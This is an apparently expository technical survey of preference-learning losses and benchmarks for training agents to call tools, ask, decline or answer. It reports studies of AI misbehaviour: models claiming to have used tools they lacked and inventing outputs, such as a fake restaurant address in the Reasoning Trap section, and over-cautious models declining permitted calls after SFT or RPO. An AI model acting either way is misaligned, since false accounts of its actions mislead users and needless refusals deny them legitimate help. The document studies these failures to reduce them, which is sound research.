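Some other losses contain a "target margin", $\gamma$, but keep falling after the reward gap exceeds it. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives their general form as $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \gamma)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected actions. When the gap reaches $\gamma$, the pair still has a weight of one half.

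### SLiC stops at a set distance

Zhao and colleagues use a hinge, a loss that falls in a straight line to zero and then stays there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(a_w \mid s) + \log\pi_\theta(a_l \mid s)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(a_{\text{ref}} \mid s)$$

The last term is an SFT loss on a target output $a_{\text{ref}}$, such as a demonstration. The hinge compares the two actions' current probabilities, without a reference model. In Davis's opening state, the model searches 50% of the time and asks 15%. With δ = 1, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the hinge raises the probability of asking relative to searching until asking is 2.7 times as likely. If the logits are independent, the model reaches that ratio at 47% for "ask" and 17% for "search".

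Once the model favours the preferred action by this factor, the pair adds nothing to the hinge loss, which suits an agent that makes most decisions correctly. But raw probabilities are a poor measure when one action is a message. An agent that nearly always asks for a postcode can word the question in hundreds of ways, so each wording is improbable. The hinge loss would keep raising the probability of one wording even though the agent already made the right decision.

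Later work measures the change from the reference model instead. Calandriello and colleagues give this version, which is now what many papers mean by SLiC:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; 1 - \beta h)$$

The hinge loss stops widening the preference gap $h$ once it reaches 1/β. If only 70% of labels favour "ask", the best gap is still 1/β, because the same gap minimises the expected hinge loss whatever the size of the majority.

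Setting a finite target for the preference gap does not stop the rest of the model's behaviour from changing. When Zhao and colleagues trained a summarisation model directly on people's comparisons of other models' summaries, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. They suspected that the other models' summaries were too different from the model's own. Training converged when they used ranked samples from the model itself.

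### IPO aims for one finite gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace DPO's problem to how it turns preferences into rewards. Its rewards depend on the log-odds of winning a comparison, which become infinite when one action always wins. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability of winning as the reward, which cannot exceed 1.

The target follows from a small example. Suppose "ask" always beats "search", and each is compared with a random draw from the two. "Ask" wins three quarters of the time, counting a draw against itself as half a win, and "search" wins one quarter. The rewards differ by one half, so under the KL penalty the best gap is $h = 1/(2\beta)$. The loss for one pair is the squared distance from that value:

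$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

If training on other pairs pushes the gap past the target, IPO reduces it again, whereas SLiC does not. Conflicting labels also reduce the gap. When 70% of the labels favour "ask", the optimal $h$ is 0.2/β for IPO, compared with 0.847/β for DPO.

β now controls where training ends. If the reference model takes each of two actions half the time and one always wins, the optimal IPO policy takes the winner 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum is 100% in all three cases.

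One drawback is that every pair has the same target gap. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this strengthens the signal from pairs whose actions are nearly equally good and weakens it for pairs where one action is clearly better. In Davis's conversation, an exchange that permanently rules out the return would get the same target gap as a slightly wasteful lookup.

IPO can also stop too soon. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can reach zero IPO loss while the worse action is still more likely, if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. The reference model favours "search" over "ask" by 1.20 in log-odds, so "search" remains more likely after IPO whenever 1/(2β) is below 1.20, or β is above about 0.42. An agent that always takes its most probable action would then still choose "search", as it did before training.

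### Cal-DPO sets a target for each action

The losses based on $h$ ignore whether the chosen action has become more likely. A gap of 5 can mean that "ask" rose by 2.5 and "search" fell by 2.5, or that they fell by 1 and 6. Xiao and colleagues keep a preference term and add a squared loss for each action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(h) + \left(u_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(u_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

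The targets are a gain of 1/(2β) in log-probability for the chosen action and an equal drop for the rejected one. The preference term contains no β and still decreases as the gap grows, so the total loss reaches its minimum slightly beyond these targets when β is large.

Xiao and colleagues define calibration as $u = r/\beta$, where $r$ is the true reward. They assign a reward of ½ to every chosen output and −½ to every rejected one because preference pairs rarely come with true rewards. The reward scale is therefore a convention rather than a known quantity, and every pair has the same reward difference of 1.

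For tool calls, the chosen action often cannot meet its target. At β = 0.1 the target is $u_w = 5$, which requires a 148-fold increase in probability. This is impossible for any action with a reference probability above 0.7%, and "ask" starts at 15%. The probability of a long reply can rise that much because each exact wording is extremely improbable, but a good tool call may start at 50%.

When the target is out of reach, the squared term keeps raising the chosen action's probability, as SFT would. In the four-action example, the loss is lowest when the agent asks 99.7% of the time and searches 0.3% of the time. The probabilities of "answer" and "decline" fall to almost zero, although the pair contains no information about either. This happens because the optimal policy satisfies $u = r/\beta - \log Z(s)$, but Cal-DPO's definition drops the last term. DPO can ignore $Z$ because it cancels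 when two actions are compared, but it does not cancel when each action has its own target.

### RPO matches a graded difference

A binary label records that "ask" is better than "search" but not by how much. Reward-aware preference optimisation, or RPO, adds a score for each action from a separate reward model $r^*$. NVIDIA introduced it in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) and trained that model with three rounds of it. Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, write the general loss as

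$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\big[\,\beta h \;\big\|\; \eta\,\Delta r\,\big], \qquad \Delta r = r^*(s,a_w) - r^*(s,a_l)$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ is a measure of distance and $\eta$ converts the reward model's units into those of the implicit reward. The loss is lowest when $h = \eta\,\Delta r/\beta$. $\mathbb{D}$ can be half the squared difference, or the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities $\sigma(\eta\,\Delta r)$ and $\sigma(\beta h)$. The slope of the KL version with respect to $\beta h$ is $\sigma(\beta h) - \sigma(\eta\,\Delta r)$, which is DPO's slope with the judges' $p$ replaced by a probability calculated from the rewards. A scaled reward difference of 0.847 therefore has the same effect as 70% agreement among judges. Plain DPO is the special case of the KL version in which every reward difference is infinite.

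Suppose that in replay the agent completes Davis's task 60% of the time after asking and 20% after searching. With η = 1 and β = 0.1, RPO's target is $h = 4$. If the success rates were 50% and 40%, its target would be $h = 1$. IPO's target would be 5 in both cases. Researchers have since used RPO to train agents to choose between calling a tool, asking, declining and answering.

The next table shows where each loss converges in Davis's opening state. It assumes independent logits, a single label preferring "ask" to "search", and the 60% and 20% success rates for RPO. SLiC is the version with a reference model, and the DPO row gives the limit as training continues indefinitely. Each cell gives the probability of "ask" and then of "search", which start at 15% and 50%.

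| Loss | Target | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| SLiC | $h \geq 1/\beta$ | 43%, 20% | 98%, under 0.1% |
| IPO | $h = 1/(2\beta)$ | 27%, 34% | 82%, 2% |
| Cal-DPO | $u_w = 1/(2\beta)$, $u_l = -1/(2\beta)$ | 43%, 17% | 99.7%, 0.3% |
| RPO | $h = 0.4/\beta$ | 25%, 37% | 73%, 4% |

The same β gives very different results under different losses, so comparing losses at a single β mostly compares the sizes of the preference gaps they target. At β = 0.5, the agent still searches more often than it asks after training with IPO or RPO. Both losses have reached their targets, which limit how far the model moves from its starting point, and that starting point was poor.

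### Experiments with finite targets

The main evidence for Cal-DPO is from 2024 and concerns chatbots. Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a general set of ranked replies. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and ARC tests science. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | SLiC | IPO | Cal-DPO |
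|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 3.2 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 21.7 |
| GSM8K | 28.1 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 27.1 | 34.9 |
| ARC | 58.3 | 61.3 | 55.4 | 60.8 | 63.2 |

Cal-DPO's lead on IFEval is large. On GSM8K, DPO lowered the SFT model's score and Cal-DPO raised it, but Cal-DPO is only about one point ahead of SLiC. The paper also highlights a 12.5% relative gain over the best competing method on MATH, a harder mathematics test, but the scores are only 2.42% and 2.15%.

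With GPT-4 as the judge, Cal-DPO's summaries beat the SFT model's 76% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO. For dialogue, the figures were 74% and 69%. Adding an SFT term to DPO, the remedy that Agentic-DPO uses, gave 69% for summaries and 65% for dialogue. During training, the chosen replies became less likely under DPO and more likely under Cal-DPO, which is the effect its separate targets were meant to have.

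*BPO* (2025) supports watching the two actions separately. It replaces the difference $u_w - u_l$ with the smaller of $u_w$ and $-u_l$, so the loss improves only if training corrects whichever action is lagging, by raising $u_w$ or lowering $u_l$. With DPO's logistic loss, this change raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 41.0% to 44.5%, although that loss still has no finite target.

There seem to be no published tests of Cal-DPO on tool-using agents. Recent agent papers such as *Davinci-Tool*, *Skill or Skip?* (2026) and *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) use the standard DPO loss. The closest evidence is from *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), which tried 16 DPO settings on τ²-Bench. It found that whether the chosen action's reward was positive was a better guide for picking a checkpoint than the size of the gap.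 This result is consistent with Cal-DPO's reasoning but does not test the Cal-DPO loss.

Sun and colleagues tested graded targets by treating one reward model as the true judge. They used it to score both the training replies and the trained models, so RPO had perfectly accurate rewards. The table shows how often each trained model beat its SFT starting point on prompts like those used in training.

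| Training on a fixed dataset | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, KL distance | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, squared distance | 63.3% | 72.1% |

Even with accurate rewards, graded targets did not beat binary labels. The KL version roughly matched DPO, and the squared version did worse. The labels in this experiment were always right, because each pair compared the best of several samples with a random one. Tool-use labels are often wrong. Graded targets may be more useful where many pairs are mislabelled or nearly tied, but this experiment cannot show that.

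### The reward behind the target

A finite target limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't correct the label. If a pair wrongly prefers "search", IPO moves the model the wrong way by 1/(2β) and then stops, while DPO keeps moving it further. RPO could do better by giving doubtful pairs a small target, but only if those pairs can be identified.

Replay gives a rough estimate of the reward difference. If asking succeeds in three of five runs and searching in one of five, the estimated difference is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.28. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives a target of 4, with a standard error of about 2.8. The true difference also changes as the agent learns, but the stored target stays at 4.

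The alternative is a trained reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), which trains a policy to match such a model's scores, acknowledges that this requires a reliable reward model, which must first be extracted from noisy preferences. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of reward quality in online experiments, where the model generated new replies during training. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat its SFT version 85.7% of the time when the true judge supplied the rewards, but only 52.9% of the time with a reward model trained on the preference data, which is barely an improvement. The reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell.

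The developer must also choose the conversion factor $\eta$. A success rate runs from 0 to 1 and a judge's score might run from 1 to 10, and the data don't determine how much implicit reward should correspond to one point on either scale. Only the ratio $\eta/\beta$ affects the final gap, so even a gap described as "calibrated" depends on the developer's choice of that ratio.

### Reward gaps and the rate of tool calls

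Even a perfectly calibrated reward gap does not make an agent call tools at the right rate. Suppose a search raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.1 in some state and carries no penalty. At β = 0.1 and η = 1, the calibrated gap is $h = 1$, which multiplies the odds of searching by 2.7. An agent that searched 10% of the time now searches 23% of the time, and one that searched 90% of the time now searches 96% of the time. If both always take their most probable action, the first never searches and the second always does, although their reward gaps are identical.

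How often a tool helps also depends on the model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, count a tool as necessary if the model gets a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. They gave four small models a calculator and 4,000 arithmetic problems, and between 26.5% and 54% of the models' decisions about whether to use the calculator did not match this standard.

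The overall call rate is a weak test because it can be nearly right even when many individual decisions are wrong. Qwen3-4B needed the calculator on 21% of the problems and called it on 18%, but two thirds of its calls were for problems it could reliably solve alone, and it made no call on 70% of the problems where it needed help. In all, 26.5% of its decisions were wrong, compared with about 32% if it had called the calculator on a random 18% of problems.

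Larger models have the same problem. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared a model's scores with no tool, with compulsory web search and with a free choice against the score it would have got by making the best choice on each question in hindsight. On 500 questions about people, places and other entities, Qwen3-30B-A3B searched 56% of the time, close to the ideal 51%. It scored 0.80, slightly below the 0.81 it got by always searching, while the best choices would have given 0.88. GPT-5.5 searched 32% of the time against an ideal 39%, and scored 0.85 against a possible 0.94. The hindsight scores are somewhat too high because they use the better of two observed results, which is sometimes better only by luck.

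This makes the direction of the preference labels at least as important as the size of the gap. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* pairs trajectories with few tool calls against trajectories with many for the same prompts. All of these pairs favour fewer calls. That helps a model like Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, where its tool-use errors were mostly unnecessary calls, but on factual questions the same model more often failed to search when it needed to. *Skill or Skip?* branches from one point in a task, forces the agent to use a skill in one branch and skip it in the other, and ranks the two by outcome and efficiency, so its pairs can favour a call in one state and oppose it in another.

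To learn from such pairs, a model must have some internal sign of when it needs help. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict this need from a model's internal activations. The classifiers were generally more accurate than the model's own reports and made better use of a limited number of tool calls. Predicting whether a call would improve the answer was much harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns. RPO needs the same information to set its target for such a pair.

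## When2Call and the choice to call, ask, decline or answer

It is hard to tell whether a call would help in a given state. One way around this is to write questions whose right decision is known from the start. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) did this in *When2Call* for four decisions: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, say that the request cannot be met, or answer directly. They built a test set from BFCL and a training set from APIGen, a similar collection, both of which already supply a correct call for every question.

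### One question, three variants

A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, first sorts the questions and keeps only those that need live information, a database or a specialised tool. Each remaining question then yields up to three versions. Suppose the tool is the customer lookup from Mei Davis's shop, which requires a first name, a last name and a postcode:

- "Find the customer ID for Mei Davis, postcode 80217." This is the original question, and the correct decision is the original call.
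- "Find the customer ID for Mei Davis." Mixtral has removed one required argument, so the agent should ask for the postcode.
- "How much did Mei Davis spend on pet supplies last year?" Mixtral has written a related question that the tool cannot answer, so the agent should decline.

Mixtral also writes the wrong options. For the second version, these would be a call with a postcode the user never gave, a refusal, and a direct answer with an invented customer ID. The third version is deliberately close to the tool's subject, whereas BFCL's irrelevance test often pairs a question with an unrelated tool, which makes the mismatch easy to notice.

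The test set has 1,295 questions that need a call, 1,062 that need a follow-up question and 1,295 that need a refusal. Ross and colleagues checked a sample by hand. They found flaws in nine of 50 questions meant for refusal, including three that a model could partly answer without a tool, and none in 50 questions with missing information.

The wrong options also provide decision-level pairs without extra work. In each pair, the correct option is the chosen action, and one of the three wrong options, picked at random, is the rejected one.

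### Correct calls against damaged calls

Ross and colleagues were worried that such pairs would make the model worse at calling tools. They therefore added an equal number of pairs in which both actions are calls. The chosen call is correct, and the rejected one lacks a required argument, has a wrong value or, where the task needs several calls, leaves some of them out. (The counts in the paper don't quite fit this ratio. The chosen action is a call in 4,500 pairs and something else in 6,000, so damaged calls can account for at most 43% of the total.)

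These pairs protect tool use indirectly. A correct call and its damaged copy usually begin with the same tokens, including the tool's name. These tokens have the same probability in both, so they cancel in the preference gap. The pair therefore trains only the part of the call where the two differ, and doesn't directly push the model towards or away from calling. It makes the model's calls more accurate and dilutes the pairs that might push the model away from calling.

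### SFT and RPO compared

Ross and colleagues trained Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 4B and 8B in three ways. The baseline used SFT on public tool-calling data. The second version added the When2Call examples to the SFT data. The third applied RPO, the loss whose target gap depends on a reward difference, to the baseline.

| Model | When2Call F1 | Tool hallucination | BFCL call accuracy | BFCL irrelevance |
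|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B baseline | 29.7 | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B SFT | 48.1 | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B RPO | 51.0 | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B baseline | 31.9 | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B SFT | 49.4 | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B RPO | 52.4 | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

The F1 score for an action is high only if the model chooses it in most of the cases that need it and in few others. Tool hallucination here means choosing to call a tool on the 258 questions that come with none, so the 8B model's errors of this kind fell from about 49 to three. The last column shows how often the model correctly refrained from calling an unrelated tool.

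The F1 scores look lower than they should because they average over all four actions, as recalculating them from the paper's counts of individual choices shows. A direct answer is never correct, so its F1 is always zero, and a perfect model would score 75 out of 100.

With SFT, both models became too cautious and lost about five or six points of call accuracy. RPO avoided this loss in the 8B model, but the 4B model still lost 3.9 points. It is unclear how much of RPO's advantage comes from the rejected actions, because the RPO models also had an extra training stage and a different mix of examples. The paper mentions no graded rewards for the pairs, so it offers little evidence about RPO's graded targets.

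The 8B model's individual choices show where it changed. Each cell gives the number of correct choices.

| Correct decision | Questions | Baseline | SFT | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 1,295 | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |
| Ask | 1,062 | 288 | 752 | 681 |
| Decline | 1,295 | 218 | 520 | 850 |

The baseline made a call on more than half of the questions where it should have asked or declined. RPO reduced that to 15%, mostly by teaching the model to decline. But the RPO model also missed 303 necessary calls, and it declined in 138 of those cases.

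### Learned phrasings

These choices come from a multiple-choice test, which takes the option with the highest probability as the model's decision. Ross and colleagues suspected that this disadvantaged the trained models, which had learned Mixtral's ways of asking and declining. To check, they had the models answer 300 of the questions in their own words and used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the answers. The 8B RPO model's F1 rose from 52.4 to 66.1, while the baseline's rose from 31.9 to 34.8.

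That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the judged scores seem to leave direct answers out of the average. GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 in the judged test were both 61.3, but its F1 could not have exceeded about 57 if averaged over all four actions. If the multiple-choice score also leaves out direct answers, the RPO model gets 69.9, slightly more than its judged score.

The steady call accuracy on BFCL is better evidence that phrasing matters. On BFCL the model writes its own calls, and the questions largely overlap with When2Call's. If the RPO model called on only 77% of them, about 82% of its calls would have to be correct to reach 62.5%, compared with 64% of the baseline's calls. Damaged-call pairs may have improved the arguments, but probably not by that much. More likely, the model gives a high probability to a familiar refusal when one is among the options, but often makes the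 call when it writes freely.

### How the mix of pairs sets the readiness to call

A model can call too often because it misjudges particular states or because it leans towards calling everywhere. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *To Call or Not to Call*, separate the two with a simple formula:

$$P(\text{call}) = \sigma(k\,m + b)$$

Here $m$ measures how much more active the model's internal features for calling are than its features for not calling, and $k$ and $b$ are fitted to its decisions. In all six small models tested, $b$ was positive, so the models favoured a call even when the two sets of features were equally active. Cancelling this offset improved accuracy on questions that needed no call by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models. It raised overall accuracy by up to five points and hardly affected necessary calls. This improvement is stronger evidence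 of a bias towards calling than the sign of $b$, because the zero point of $m$ depends on how the features are averaged.

Preference pairs can teach a model to tell states apart, which changes $m$, or shift its general readiness to call, which changes $b$. Only pairs that compare a call with another action directly affect that readiness. If the three question types in When2Call are equally common, a call is the chosen action in three of every nine ordinary pairs and the rejected action in two, so the mix slightly favours calling.

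Even so, the 8B model called less after training. The baseline already chose a call on 97% of the questions that needed one, so training it to call more could barely improve that figure. If training it not to call on the other questions also affected these, it could only reduce the number of calls.

One-sided data has a stronger effect. When Ross and colleagues added SFT examples that paired tools with unrelated questions, the 4B model called tools too rarely. They got the best results from SFT on When2Call with two tool-calling examples for every example of asking or declining. *TOUMAII* has the opposite imbalance, with no questions for which every tool is irrelevant. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on it came to favour calling over abstaining, and its accuracy on BFCL's Live questions rose from 76.5% to 77.6%.

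*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* uses preference pairs in which the preferred response always makes fewer tool calls. Training on them cut a 32-billion-parameter model's tool use by 82.8% while its accuracy rose by 3%. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), the rejected response is an invented call in some pairs and a needless refusal in others.

Making a model call tools more or less often overall is a crude remedy if it can't tell which calls it needs. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts instead of training, telling models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Each call per task that this removed lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones, where it needed the tools most. A simple classifier did much better. It used the model's internal state before the model began to write to decide whether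 the reply should start with a sentence for or against calling a tool. This cut calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

### When a direct answer is right

When2Call leaves out questions that a model could answer alone, so a direct answer always counts as wrong. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore covers only one kind of tool use. A small model might manage arithmetic without a calculator but do better with one, and the right choice depends on how much the extra time and computation matter. In the training pairs, a direct answer is often rejected and never chosen. This could teach a model to avoid answering even when it knows the answer, a problem the benchmark cannot detect.

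Needless calls can also cause errors. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* examined school mathematics problems that each model solved at least half the time without tools. On these problems, Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% when it had tools, and GPT-5.2's fell from 99.3% to 95.0%.

Wu and colleagues, who compared no tool, a compulsory tool and a free choice, use the first two scores to define the value of a call. If these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are $s_{\text{without}}$ and $s_{\text{with}}$, the tool's utility is

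$$\Delta = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}$$

A call helps if Δ is positive, and it is worth making if the expected Δ outweighs the call's downsides. The model *needs* help if $s_{\text{without}}$ is below an acceptable level. Δ can never exceed $1 - s_{\text{without}}$, so a lower score without the tool leaves more room for improvement, but the tool will not necessarily help a model that needs it.

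GPT-OSS-120B needed help on 350 of 500 questions about people, places and other entities. Web search improved its factual accuracy on 44% of these. Search worsened 32% of its answers to the 150 questions it could already answer well. Overall, 58% of the answers stayed in the same broad accuracy band.

Models also err in different directions. On the same questions, when allowed to choose whether to search, Llama 3.2 3B searched every time. Mistral 3.1 24B never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. GPT-OSS-120B searched on 30% of the questions, but the best choices in hindsight required searching on 61%. A training set that discourages calls would help some of these models and harm others.

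Calling a tool whenever a model is predicted to need one can lower its score. Wu and colleagues used a classifier that predicts need to decide when Mistral should call a tool, and its score on the entity questions rose from 0.70 to 0.79. On hard arithmetic problems, the same method raised its calculator use from 5% to 43% but lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.43. Llama 3.2 3B had even more trouble with the calculator, scoring 0.02 when it called it on 97% of the problems and 0.14 when a budget limited it to 20%.

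One could label preference pairs by Δ, much as *Skill or Skip?* ranks its two branches. That would remove When2Call's assumption about direct answers. But every model would need its own labels and, as with replay, each label would need several runs.

### DiaTool-DPO and whole dialogues

When2Call tests one decision at a time, but asking for a postcode is useful only if the agent then makes the right call with the reply. In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) train on whole dialogues instead. They started with existing conversations that had complete requests and had GPT-4 Turbo write versions with missing details. To create requests that the agent should decline, they removed the tool it needed.

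The two dialogues in a pair start with the same request and tool list. When the request is incomplete, the assistant in the chosen dialogue asks for the missing details before calling the tool, while in a rejected one it invents them and calls at once. When the request is complete, the assistant in the chosen dialogue calls immediately, while in a rejected one it asks unnecessary questions. The data therefore penalises both too few and too many questions.

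Dialogue length creates a complication. When the agent needs to ask, the chosen dialogue is always longer, and when it needs to decline, the rejected one is. Adding up the implicit rewards of all decisions would give the longer dialogue more terms. Jung and colleagues instead take a weighted average. In a dialogue of $T$ decisions, the weight of decision $t$, counting from zero, is

$$w_t = \frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\left(1-\gamma^{T-k}\right)}$$

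With γ close to 1, three decisions get weights of about 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so earlier ones count more. A refusal in a single turn gets a weight of 1. The loss also subtracts a fixed target margin from the preference gap.

Jung and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on 16,794 pairs and tested it on a Korean benchmark. They also ran further SFT on the chosen dialogues alone, a control that many studies omit. The table gives the proportion of correct responses.

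| Training | Calls | Asking for details | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.843 | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| SFT, then SFT on chosen dialogues | 0.457 | 0.806 | 0.913 |
| SFT, then DPO without weights or margin | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| SFT, then DiaTool-DPO | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.913 |

Extra SFT taught the model to ask but nearly halved its accuracy on calls. DPO without the weights or margin taught it to ask equally well without that drop in accuracy. This is good evidence that rejected actions can teach a model when *not* to ask, which demonstrations of asking did not do.

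The evidence for the weights and margin is weaker. The scores in the last two columns are all consistent with tests of 36 and 23 items, so the full method's advantage over simpler DPO would be about four items for asking and one for declining. Each result comes from a single training run. The benchmark supplies the correct conversation up to each test point, so it doesn't test whether the agent can complete a dialogue after making mistakes.

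Results for declining varied between models. LLaMA improved slightly, but the score of a proprietary 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.913 to 0.826. Declining is the chosen behaviour in 1,129 preference pairs and the rejected one in 5,303. Jung and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of pairs that teach declining, but the much larger number that penalise it may also have contributed.

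### Reinforcement learning and uncertainty

Reinforcement learning can train the same decisions without a fixed set of pairs. If it rewards only correct final answers, the call rate depends on how well the model already uses its tools. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive this for a single question in an idealised model:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

$I$ is the probability of using a tool, and $C$ and $D$ are the success rates with and without one. Tool use becomes more common only if attempts with a tool succeed more often than attempts without one.

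In their experiments, three versions of one model were trained on different SFT data and then went through the same reinforcement learning. All three finished with an accuracy between 66% and 68%, but they used tools on 75%, 21% and 5% of questions. Without tools, the first version's accuracy stayed the same and the other two improved by nearly three points. Overall, none of them benefited from having tools, and measuring accuracy only with tools would not have shown this.

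Training can also reward the decision itself. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the When2Call training set with GRPO and found that this made it overconfident. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is low when the model gives its own words a high probability. Before training, correct decisions tended to have lower perplexity than wrong ones, and the two distributions overlapped by 34.5%, compared with 70.2% after GRPO.

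Their method, TRUST, multiplies the reward for a correct decision by

$$c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{wrong}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{correct}}}{0.1}\right)$$

where the two terms are the average perplexities of wrong and correct decisions in that state. The factor is close to 1 when the model is clearly more certain of the correct decision and close to 0 in the opposite case. Separate rewards cover the answer and its format. With TRUST, the overlap after training was 35.3%. The next table gives percentages for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. ToolSandbox is a separate benchmark of tool use in conversations.

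| Training | When2Call accuracy | Tool hallucination | False direct answers | BFCL multi-turn | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 41.5 | 17.1 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| GRPO | 72.5 | 5.7 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 39.4 |
| TRUST | 80.8 | 17.8 | 5.1 | 49.6 | 56.4 |

GRPO nearly eliminated calls to unavailable tools, but the model gave more unsupported direct answers and did far worse in longer tasks. On ToolSandbox, it became very good at recognising when information was missing but poor at completing tasks, much like the over-cautious SFT models. TRUST avoided most of these problems, though it hallucinated tools three times as often as GRPO and scored slightly below the untrained model on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

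It is less clear why TRUST works. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, and every attempt in a group has the same $c$, so $c$ cancels out if the attempts differ only in their decisions. $c$ can affect training only by changing how much the decision counts relative to the answer and format, and it makes the decision count *less* when the model is more certain of the wrong decision. Still, removing $c$ lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.5%. Zhou and colleagues did not train the same model on When2Call's preference pairs, so it is unclear whether TRUST would beat RPO.

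## The Reasoning Trap and the cost of training against invented tools

When Zhou and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on the decisions in When2Call, it almost stopped calling tools it didn't have but became much worse at long tasks. In *The Reasoning Trap*, by contrast, a model trained with GRPO to complete tool tasks got better at them but began to invent tools nearly every time it lacked one. Training it further with DPO partly reversed both changes. The paper concludes that reducing hallucination "unavoidably" makes an agent less useful, a much stronger claim than its experiment supports.

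### Two tests without a suitable tool

Unlike When2Call, *The Reasoning Trap* also counts the use of an irrelevant tool as tool hallucination. Its test requests are written for 296 tools (an appendix gives 349). Each request needs one particular tool, which is always missing.

In the no-tool test, the model has no tools and the user asks for one by name, such as a tool that looks up a restaurant's address. In the distractor test, the model has one irrelevant tool and the user describes a task. For example, a driver wants a different route, but the only tool recalibrates the car's sensors.

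The right response in both tests is to state that the necessary tool is missing. A second language model judges the responses, and it counts a direct answer as a hallucination too, since the tested model had no way to find the answer. When asked for the restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote that it had used the tool and gave an address on "Delicious St, Foodville".

### What reinforcement learning changed

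The Reasoning Trap starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already hallucinated often, and trains it with ReCall, a GRPO recipe in which the model writes out its reasoning before calling a tool and earns a reward for completing the task. The tasks come from SynTool, a synthetic set of problems that need several tools. The table also includes a version trained without the written reasoning and two attempts to repair the ReCall model.

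| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with written reasoning (ReCall-7B) | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B with an extra instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training with GRPO on school mathematics, with no tools involved, also raised both hallucination rates. This suggests that the increase under SynTool was not simply due to the model learning to expect a tool for every problem.

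The Reasoning Trap attributes most of the increase in hallucination to the written reasoning. Its comparison is not quite fair, because the model trained without reasoning learned much less, gaining 0.06 in reward compared with 0.23 for the model trained with it. Even so, for each unit of reward gained, hallucination in the no-tool test rose about twice as much with reasoning as without it.

The effect varies a lot between models. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B, a newer model, raised its no-tool rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests, but raised its distractor rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. A model can therefore reason at length and still rarely invent a tool, although misusing an irrelevant one seems harder to avoid.

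### The two repairs

The prompt-only repair added an instruction for ReCall-7B not to use any tools that were not explicitly provided. It changed almost nothing, but it was a weak test of prompting. The same prompt allows the model to keep calling functions until it has an answer. The new instruction also doesn't forbid misusing an irrelevant tool that is provided, which is a large part of what the distractor test measures.

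For DPO, the researchers built pairs for two situations:

- When the necessary tool is missing, the chosen response admits this, and the rejected one invents the tool and its output.
- When the tool is available, the chosen response uses it correctly, and the rejected one needlessly refuses.

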